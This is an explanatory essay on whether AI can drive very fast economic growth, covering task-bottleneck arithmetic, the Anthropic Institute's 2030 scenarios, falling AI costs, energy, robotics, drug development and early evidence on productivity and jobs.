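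AI might also bring a single large gain in productivity without a lasting acceleration in growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI with a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. A tool that improves research, as the microscope did, can raise growth for much longer. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

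### Bottleneck tasks

Both mechanisms have their full effect only if machines can do every task. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links, can limit the gains from automating the rest. The size of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is below 1, more of one task is a poor replacement for less of another, as in a hospital that has unlimited free diagnoses but still needs nurses.

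At an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for average speed. A traveller who covers half the distance in no time at all halves the length of the journey, so the average speed only doubles. Similarly, an economy that gets half its tasks done for free doubles its output. The workers who used to do those tasks can then move to the other half, which doubles output again. In general, making a share *s* of tasks free multiplies output by

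1/(1 − *s*)^2

where one factor of 1/(1 − *s*) comes from the free tasks and the other from the workers who move.

| Share of tasks made free | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks | Yearly growth if the change takes 15 years and workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 9.7% |
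| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 36% |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 85% |

These gains add to ordinary growth. They are capped at any share below 100%, so growth without limit requires *s* to approach 1. To sustain 15% annual growth through automation alone, an economy would have to automate about 7% of its remaining tasks each year. This could become harder over time, because people will presumably automate the easier tasks first.

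The table also assumes that automated tasks cost nothing. If half of all tasks became ten times cheaper, output would rise 2.3-fold, and if they became a hundred times cheaper, 3.3-fold. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first large fall in cost, and even very large further reductions add little until AI can do more kinds of work.

The gain in output depends heavily on the elasticity. For any elasticity *σ* below 1, the exponent in the formula is 1/(1 − *σ*), so making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 2.5 if *σ* is 0.25 and by 32 if it is 0.8. If *σ* is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, because people can eventually do without the scarce tasks.

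The evidence for any particular value is thin. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which originated in an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. They report that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in a 2026 paper, use evidence on how easily capital replaces labour to narrow the range, and assume a value below 0.5. With a value that low, automating half of all tasks would raise output less than fourfold. A central question of Jones's October 2025 seminar, the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, was whether bottlenecks sharply limit any acceleration over the next two decades.

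Erdil and Besiroglu have a good reply to the argument from bottlenecks, which is that a ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast output can reach it. If automating half of all tasks took 40 years, the fourfold gain would add 3.5% a year to growth. If it took five years, it would add 32%. Growth would then fall back, but people would keep the fourfold gain, which is more than the average American gained from the past half-century of growth.

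Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which, with the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. This result surprised the people who built the model. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Under the bottleneck formula, making 30% of tasks free doubles output. An economy growing by 20% a year doubles in about four years, which suggests that growth at that pace would last only about that long unless AI automated more tasks.

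### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, gets a far smaller number by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. According to *Productivity growth*, an explainer on such forecasts, he assumes that about a fifth of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, or 5% of all tasks. He estimates a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average saving of around 13% of each task's full cost. The gain is less than 0.07% a year, which Harford (2025) rounds to 0.1 percentage points in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, a comparison of growth forecasts.

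The method is sound for small changes. Saving 13% on 5% of what an economy does cannot raise its productivity by much more than 0.66%. But Acemoglu's inputs largely reflect what researchers knew in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and agents could manage only tasks of a few minutes. The calculation also counts only savings on existing work, not new products or faster research.

Korinek and colleagues use almost the same formula with newer data:

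productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *g*

Here 0.6 is the share of income that goes to labour, *m* the share of labour's tasks that AI can affect, *d* how often people use AI for those tasks, and *g* the gain in log productivity when they do. For mid-2026 they put *m* at 14%, based on work-related use of Claude, and *d* at 10%, based on surveys of firms. Field trials suggest a *g* of about 0.30 to 0.45, meaning that people are 35 to 57% more productive at the tasks they use AI for.

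With these inputs, the formula implies that AI has already raised American productivity by 0.25 to 0.4%. Acemoglu's total for the decade is less than three times as large. The estimate is calculated from usage data, and nobody has observed the gain in national statistics. It also depends on field trials, which may overstate the gains if firms tend to test AI where they expect it to work. But it suggests that his inputs were too low. If use doubles by 2030 and *m* reaches 20%, with *g* at 0.30, the formula's result would exceed his figure.

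### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues build a full model of the American economy to 2030 around this formula. Anthropic published it in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the model as the work of the company's economics team. The paper says its views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to his profile at Clearer Thinking. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in the subject, but the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change the main assumptions in an online tool.

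The model divides work into tasks. AI can help a worker with a task or do it alone, and it can lead to new tasks for people. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which include management, law and office work and employ about 62% of American workers. Workers who lose their jobs have to look for others, often in occupations that AI doesn't affect, and firms respond to higher returns by investing more. Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions and don't assign a probability to any of them.

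| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of labour's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030, compared with no AI** | | | |
| Total factor productivity | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
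| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario amounts to about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7% reached at the peak of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work, output grows fast enough to double every four and a half years, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

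The productivity gain is the product of several inputs, so it is large only if every input is high. The formula gives a gain of 14% with the extreme scenario's inputs, but replacing any one of them with its modest value lowers the gain to between 5% and 6%. For example, most of the gain would disappear if AI could do half of all tasks very well but people used it for only a fifth of them.

More than half of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from investment. In the model, American capital is worth about 3.5 times yearly output, which would be about $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. The extreme scenario adds 56% to that, or about $66 trillion of data centres, power plants, buildings and machines. Adding that much in the three and a half years from mid-2026 would take $19 trillion a year, more than half of current US annual output. Foreign savers could pay for some of it, but companies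 would still have to make the chips and construct the buildings.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge assuming more investment than historical saving rates would produce. They reason that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. When they make investment one-third as responsive to returns, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21% instead of 32%. Even that lower figure requires about $39 trillion of extra capital, so growth in the scenario may be too fast even if AI improves as quickly as they assume.

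The most surprising result is that faster innovation adds very little by 2030. In the extreme scenario, research spending rises by about a third, in line with GDP, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher. If research spending stayed that much higher, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades. In the model, the return to research effort for the economy as a whole is 0.35, far below the 1.2 to 1.9 that other researchers have estimated for AI software.

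This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI, and that research spending rises only as the economy grows. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from recursive self-improvement in their assumed productivity figures. They note that the model therefore cannot produce a singularity, and they call its innovation effects "likely a lower bound". Korinek also co-authored the 2026 model in which feedback between software and chips can produce explosive growth, so he does not regard the small effect as settled.

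The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It omits government policy, recessions and catastrophes as well. Acemoglu, Cunningham and the economist Benjamin Moll were among the reviewers of a draft. Anthropic says some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what was already visible. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

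Public discussion has already lost some of these qualifications. The Financial Express article *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026 that "one internal economic model suggests" American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Clark conceded that the number sounded far-fetched but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. The figure comes from the model's extreme scenario, which also requires very rapid adoption and the investment boom. The newspaper adds that the figure is not a prediction.

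### The case against double-digit growth

In a September 2026 essay, Moll and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, consider it extremely unlikely that AI will lead to double-digit growth in rich countries in the next 10 to 15 years, according to a short notice of the essay (OODA Loop, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). Imas is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind (*What remains scarce after AGI*, a 2026 interview), so economists who work for AI companies evidently do not all share the leaders' expectations.

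The notice lists the forecasts that Moll and Imas dispute. Amodei has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed his post. In the notice, this is interpreted as growth of 100% a year, which would make the economy about 1,000 times larger in a decade. But Douglas may have meant much slower growth, because two doublings in ten years require only 15% a year.

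No rich country has sustained even the lowest of these growth rates. In the *Asterisk* debate, Besiroglu replies that poorer countries have often had double-digit growth as they caught up. Those countries built factories, roads and power stations quickly enough to grow by 10% a year, which weakens the objection that physical construction is too slow. But, like Amodei's East Asian examples, they could adopt existing technologies and sell to customers who were already rich. In the richest economies, AI would also have to invent much of the new technology.

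Demand could also hold growth back. In an interview with the economics newsletter empiricrafting, Imas discusses two models in which AI leads to negative growth. A collapse in demand is one of the dangers they cover. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 50 cents. If 15% of GDP moved from workers to owners, as in the extreme scenario, consumer spending would fall by 6% of GDP. Firms might then cut production even though they could make more than ever. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model. The investment boom in their extreme scenario would far exceed the lost spending, so the danger would be greatest if investment slowed after many people had already lost their jobs.

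What people want to buy also affects how much AI can add to measured growth. Trammell explains that real consumption growth is the average of each good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. If people spend 5% of their money on AI services and use twice as many each year, those services add 5 percentage points to growth. For total growth to reach 15%, consumption of everything else, including housing, meals out and childcare, would still have to grow by an average of about 10.5%. If AI services became so cheap that they took only 1% of spending, the same doubling would add 1 point.

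The goods that improve fastest often become a smaller part of the economy, so average growth depends mostly on the goods that improve slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect. AI could overcome it by making the slower goods abundant too, which would require robots for many of them. But Imas expects a large future market for goods that people value because of human involvement. Better machines would not remove that bottleneck, because it comes from people's preferences.

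Trammell also warns that prosperity and GDP can grow at different rates. With robots that can copy themselves, he thinks either could explode without the other.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll offered a bet against explosive growth, which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others accepted. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not qualify. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

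MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Imas has not bet. MacAskill's side breaks even on average at these 4-to-1 odds if the chance of such growth is 20%. Someone who put the chance at 30% would expect to gain $5,000 on a $10,000 stake.

The odds are only a rough guide to what the bettors believe. Winning $40,000 matters less in a world where everyone is quickly getting richer, which should make people demand better odds before betting on fast growth. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. The bet is also an honour commitment with no money set aside, and a catastrophe could prevent anyone from collecting.

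MacAskill's side would win the bet under Anthropic's extreme scenario. The scenario's growth rate of 15.4% is logarithmic, equal to about 16.6% in ordinary terms, or a little over 16% per person if the population grows as slowly as the model's labour force. The substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4%, would fall far short in 2030. At an elasticity of 0.5, and if growth would otherwise be 2%, reaching 15% through automation alone would require making about 6% of all remaining tasks free in a single year. In the model's figures for mid-2026, people use AI in only about 1.4% of task instances, and it makes that work cheaper but not free.

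## The price of AI work, energy, robots and laboratory science

For growth of 15% a year, firms would need, in addition to capable software, AI that can do whole jobs cheaply, power stations to run it, machines to do physical work, and laboratories that can test ideas about as fast as AI proposes them. The evidence is strongest on the price of AI work, but researchers disagree widely even about that.

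### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

AI companies usually charge for their models by the token. In late 2022, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20. By October 2024, a model of the same ability cost $0.07 per million tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The price fell by a factor of about 19 a year.

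Newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question, so the fall in price per token can exaggerate the saving. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies prices by the number of tokens that models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. On the science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores but only 1.7-fold at the lowest.

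Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In their most striking example, answering a science question cost $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that costs drop by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, but by 32% a quarter two years later. These rates equal yearly falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold.

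Developers can also train models to score highly on well-known tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which suggests that some of the measured saving comes from this training.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model ability and estimates that the price per token at constant ability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a $100 bill for the same AI use would fall to $60 after a year, compared with $8 at Emberson and Roodman's rate.

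Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, so their rate applies to a customer who always switches to whichever such model is cheapest. Zhu instead covers the whole market, including the expensive models that many firms keep using. He found that existing models barely changed in price, and that the saving came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones.

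Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a yearly fall of about 10% to one of 59%. Two months account for half of the total decline, so a few months of prices are a poor guide to the trend. His index did not fall from January to July 2026, but at the end of that period OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of a larger model, Terra, by 20% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

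### The cost of a finished job

The evidence on the price of a completed task is even weaker. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this because he could not tell from his data whether the price had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

Moving from assistants to agents also increases the number of tokens customers pay for. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens on a programming task as a model uses on a typical reasoning question. If providers charged the same price for every token, a 13-fold annual fall in that price would offset the increase in just over three years, and a 40% annual fall would take 16 years. This calculation overstates the extra cost because agents repeatedly reread the same text, and providers often charge less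 for reread text.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that the leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at their 50% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. It argues that AI bills have risen because models now complete longer tasks.

Checking an AI agent's work may cost more than running the agent. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a two-hour job, an agent costs $3 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a reviewer earning $50 an hour needs 20 minutes to check each attempt. If attempts succeed or fail independently, one good result takes two attempts on average and costs about $39 rather than $100, including $6 for the agent. Making the agent free would save about 15% of the $39, while halving the checking time would save over 40%.

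Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending. Training costs have also risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Households may soon be able to get the previous year's best AI for almost nothing but still be unable to afford the current year's.

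If computing costs fall by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years. If they fall by 40% a year, which is Zhu's figure, the same job would cost $47 million.

Neither saving depends on superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why the saving they describe might be smaller. Much useful work may need larger models, and companies may reserve new computing power for research. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI helps attackers as well as defenders, so a bank could spend more on AI just to stay as safe as it is now.

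### Will intelligence cost as much as electricity?

At current prices, AI is a long way from Altman's prediction that intelligence will cost little more than electricity.

*How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, gives the cost of a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Its electricity figures imply a draw of about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. A Blackwell Ultra chip itself draws 1.4 kilowatts, according to TechRadar, and the rest goes to memory, networking, cooling and other equipment. At the average American industrial price of 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one chip for an hour costs about 21 cents. The table adds the cost of the rack, spread over either five or three years, and the highest facility cost in Wing VC's range.

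| Cost of one chip for one hour | Rack lasts five years | Rack lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Rack and installation | $1.81 | $3.01 |
| Rest of the facility | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| Total | $2.45 | $3.65 |
| Electricity's share | 9% | 6% |

Epoch AI's model of a large data centre gives a similar result. It puts the total cost at $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. At the same electricity price, running a megawatt of equipment all year costs about $806,000, or 9% of the total, excluding electricity for cooling.

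Customers pay more than these costs. The median rental price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). Part of that rise probably reflects more powerful chips entering the market, but there was also a severe shortage in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rental prices for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour.

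Everything except electricity would have to become 91 to 94% cheaper for the total in the table to fall to twice the cost of electricity. Automated construction might help, but most of the money goes on chips, which are made in some of the world's most complex factories. Operators could save more in the short run by keeping their machines busy. *From Chips to Grids*, published by interface, reports that clusters shared by several clients typically run at 30 to 40% of capacity. At 35%, each useful hour costs about $7, and doubling the use would roughly halve that.

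Altman's larger claim could be true even if this prediction is wrong. An algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the computation reduces both hardware and electricity costs. Through such improvements, a job could become a thousand times cheaper while electricity remained 9% of its cost.

### Electricity for data centres and for everyone else

Other estimates of the energy used for a chatbot answer are about as small as Altman's. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical Gemini query. Epoch AI estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

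Total electricity use is much larger because of the number of users and the growth of agents. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates, as reported by Our World in Data, that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up from 270 in 2020. Another estimate, which includes cryptocurrency mining, is 788 TWh. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030.

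The IEA's 485 TWh is about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and growth to 945 TWh would add another 1.4% of today's supply. The increase would be easy to supply if it were spread evenly, but companies build data centres close together, so a few local grids have to meet most of the demand. The IEA reported that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and estimated that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. It expected renewables to supply nearly half of the extra electricity, and gas and coal to supply much of the rest.

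Future efficiency gains may be smaller than past ones. Companies once saved a great deal of energy by moving their computing from small, wasteful server rooms to large data centres. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI companies already use large, efficient sites, so they cannot make that saving. But interface found that operators often leave part of their contracted grid capacity unused, and using that capacity would be quicker than waiting for a new power line.

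None of this would make energy abundant for other people. Doubling the world's electricity supply would require about 3.7 terawatts of additional average output, roughly 120 times the 30 or so gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. If solar panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, this would take 18 terawatts of panels, plus overnight storage and transmission lines. Electricity is also only about a fifth of the world's energy use, and much of the rest is fuel for vehicles, heating and industry.

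Cheap generation doesn't guarantee cheap electricity. If half of a household's bill pays for wires, maintenance and administration, free generation would only halve the bill. AI could help to design better reactors, batteries and grids, and robots could help to build them. Until that happens, data centres draw on the same supply as households and factories, so AI makes energy scarcer where data centres cluster.

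### Robots that work and robots that build robots

Altman's forecast of useful robots in 2027 is interesting only if it means general-purpose robots that can do many kinds of work in places not designed for them. Specialized robots are already useful, since industrial arms have welded cars for decades and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours of operation, helping to make more than 30,000 cars. This was paid production work, but it was one repetitive job in a controlled space, and the figures come from the robots' manufacturer. Figure also said that the robots' forearms failed more often than any other part.

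A robot that does one job reliably does not meet the more ambitious reading of Altman's forecast. It would be stronger evidence if one model learned dozens of jobs at several companies and independent observers counted how often people had to step in. Altman could still prove right in 2027, particularly since he wrote only that such robots "may" arrive.

His plan for robots that build robots begins with a million humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025. If shipments doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass a million during 2031, but many of the early machines would have worn out by then. Many humanoids also go to laboratories and exhibitions instead of factories.

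How quickly a fleet could then multiply depends on three quantities:

growth rate = *h*/*W* − 1/*T*

Here *h* is the number of hours a robot works each year, *W* the hours of robot work needed to make another robot, and *T* the number of years a robot lasts. *W* has to include mining, refining, chip-making and transport as well as final assembly. Suppose every robot spends 6,000 hours a year making robots and lasts four years. If a new robot takes 12,000 hours of work, the fleet doubles in just under three years. At 6,000 hours it doubles in about 11 months, but at 24,000 hours the robots can only replace those that wear out.

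Nobody has measured *W*, because no group of robots runs a whole supply chain. The formula assumes that robots can do every step. If they need motors or chips from ordinary factories whose output grows by 20% a year, the fleet cannot grow much faster than that for long.

### Can AI speed up medicine tenfold?

Amodei makes a stronger case for fast progress in medicine, but most of his five limits on what intelligence can achieve apply to drug development.

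| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a biological target | Reading research and finding patterns in genetic data | Collecting data on what causes the disease |
| Designing a molecule | Predicting protein shapes and screening candidates | Making the best candidates and testing them |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Planning experiments and analysing results | Waiting for cells and animals to respond |
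| Human trials | Finding suitable patients and choosing doses | Recruiting people and seeing whether they recover |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Review by regulators |

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. The company says this took about 18 months, much less than usual. Human testing then took over three years to produce the results that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, from a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results are encouraging, but regulators normally require larger and longer trials before they approve a drug.

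If the path through regulation takes 7.5 years, the middle of Amodei's range, and the earlier research takes another five, a drug needs 12.5 years. AI that did all the early research instantly would cut this to 7.5 years, making the process 1.7 times faster, far short of the tenfold acceleration Amodei has in mind.

Progress also depends on how many drugs succeed each year, and AI could increase that number without shortening any trial. If AI raised the share of drugs entering human trials that reach patients from one in ten to one in five, the same clinics and volunteers would produce twice as many treatments. Developers could also run more trials at once, but ten times as many trials of the same size would need ten times as many patients.

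A drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients, because the number a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. This supports Amodei's view that intelligence can get around some of its limits. A larger effect helps less when a disease develops slowly. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia have to wait to see who develops dementia, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts it.

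In 2020 developers took Covid-19 vaccines from a published genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in under a year, partly by running stages in parallel and starting manufacture before they had results. Infections were also so common that the trials could show within months whether the vaccines worked. Governments could repeat the faster procedures for other drugs, but for most diseases trials will take longer to show whether a drug works.

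Simulation might eventually replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues doubt it can replace them all, because new organisms are too complex to simulate precisely over long periods and chemical reactions take a fixed time. An AI could propose a thousand mechanisms for a disease in an afternoon, and a laboratory could then need years to find out which are real.

Even when a discovery is confirmed, it can be unclear how much AI contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

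If the group is right, people had already done much of the slow work of gathering data. Claude might still have found something valuable that the researchers had missed, but this would not show that AI can compress four years of laboratory work, because that work had already taken place. Comparing what the group knew beforehand with what Claude found would help show how much Claude contributed.

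## What the economic record shows so far, and what forecasters expect

AI's effect on work is easiest to track in software development, because developers adopted it early and their tools record most of what they do. AI has a large effect on some coding tasks, but a smaller effect on the software that reaches customers, and its effect is hard to detect in national statistics.

### From faster coding to finished software

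*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with AI completed isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster in controlled experiments. Results on real projects are less consistent. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI. They still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so the two- and threefold gains that scientists reported to Altman may also be overestimates.

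A study by He and colleagues examined newer tools over a longer period. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a developer submits and colleagues approve. The researchers obtained 28 months of records on 802 developers. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same.

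Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company's output per developer roughly doubled, but only in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The causal effect may be smaller than a doubling. With strict controls for company-wide changes in each month, the estimated gain was 50%. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most enthusiastic may have gained the most. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Even there, developers gained very little on the oldest code.

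Because of the extra code, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but a poor design decision can take years to cause trouble.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Those figures would fit a simple case in which coding is 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before.

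Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so even the 30% may overstate the benefit to users. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) similarly complains that almost all studies of AI and growth estimate how much more people could produce, while few address what the extra output is for. If software development made up 2% of an economy, a 30% rise in the value of its output would add a one-time 0.6% to GDP, or less if customers didn't want the extra programs.

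### Firms and jobs

Outside software, there is less evidence of any effect. Acemoglu sees little sign of wide adoption beyond coding and says AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" (Fortune, 2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

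Large companies have moved faster, but with little visible effect on their earnings. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that report any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Managers may find it hard to trace a change in profit to one technology. Still, this share includes firms that report even a small effect, so it should have risen if agents were already saving large firms a lot of money.

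AI's effect on jobs is disputed. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the gap was 19%. Employment among older workers in the same occupations changed little.

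One objection, raised in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, is that the decline began around the first release of ChatGPT, which was nowhere near good enough to replace anyone. The US central bank was also raising interest rates quickly at the time, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

Other studies make AI a less likely cause, at least for the early part of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young Danish workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Davis found that American employment had lagged in sectors highly exposed to AI since late 2022, while wages there had not fallen. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review these findings in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and conclude that AI's effect is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

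Among nearly 22,000 American companies, the heaviest investors in AI increased white-collar staff by 10.2% and entry-level staff by 12%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026). This counts against the idea that firms adopting AI have stopped hiring beginners, but it doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing firm has money for both AI and new staff.

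The economist Luis Garicano notes that employment has not dropped sharply even among translators, customer service agents and programmers, the three groups he expected AI to affect most (Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers have measured a gap for young workers but have not established its cause. The gap grew from 13% to 19% as AI improved, which one would expect if AI were responsible, but it also began earlier than one would expect.

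### Productivity and the data-centre boom

American productivity growth looks strong at first sight. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of GDP, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

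| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019, yearly average | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019, yearly average | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, and output per hour is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been on the old trend. But that period began three years before ChatGPT was released, and growth was faster in 2024, when AI agents could do very little, than in the past year. AI may have added to growth while other influences faded, but the totals give no reason to think it is the main cause.

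A single quarter's figure is even less informative. The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9% (RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026)), more than twice the rate for that year as a whole. The Bureau has just revised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision raised the level of productivity by almost 0.2%, roughly half of what Korinek and colleagues estimate AI had added in total by mid-2026.

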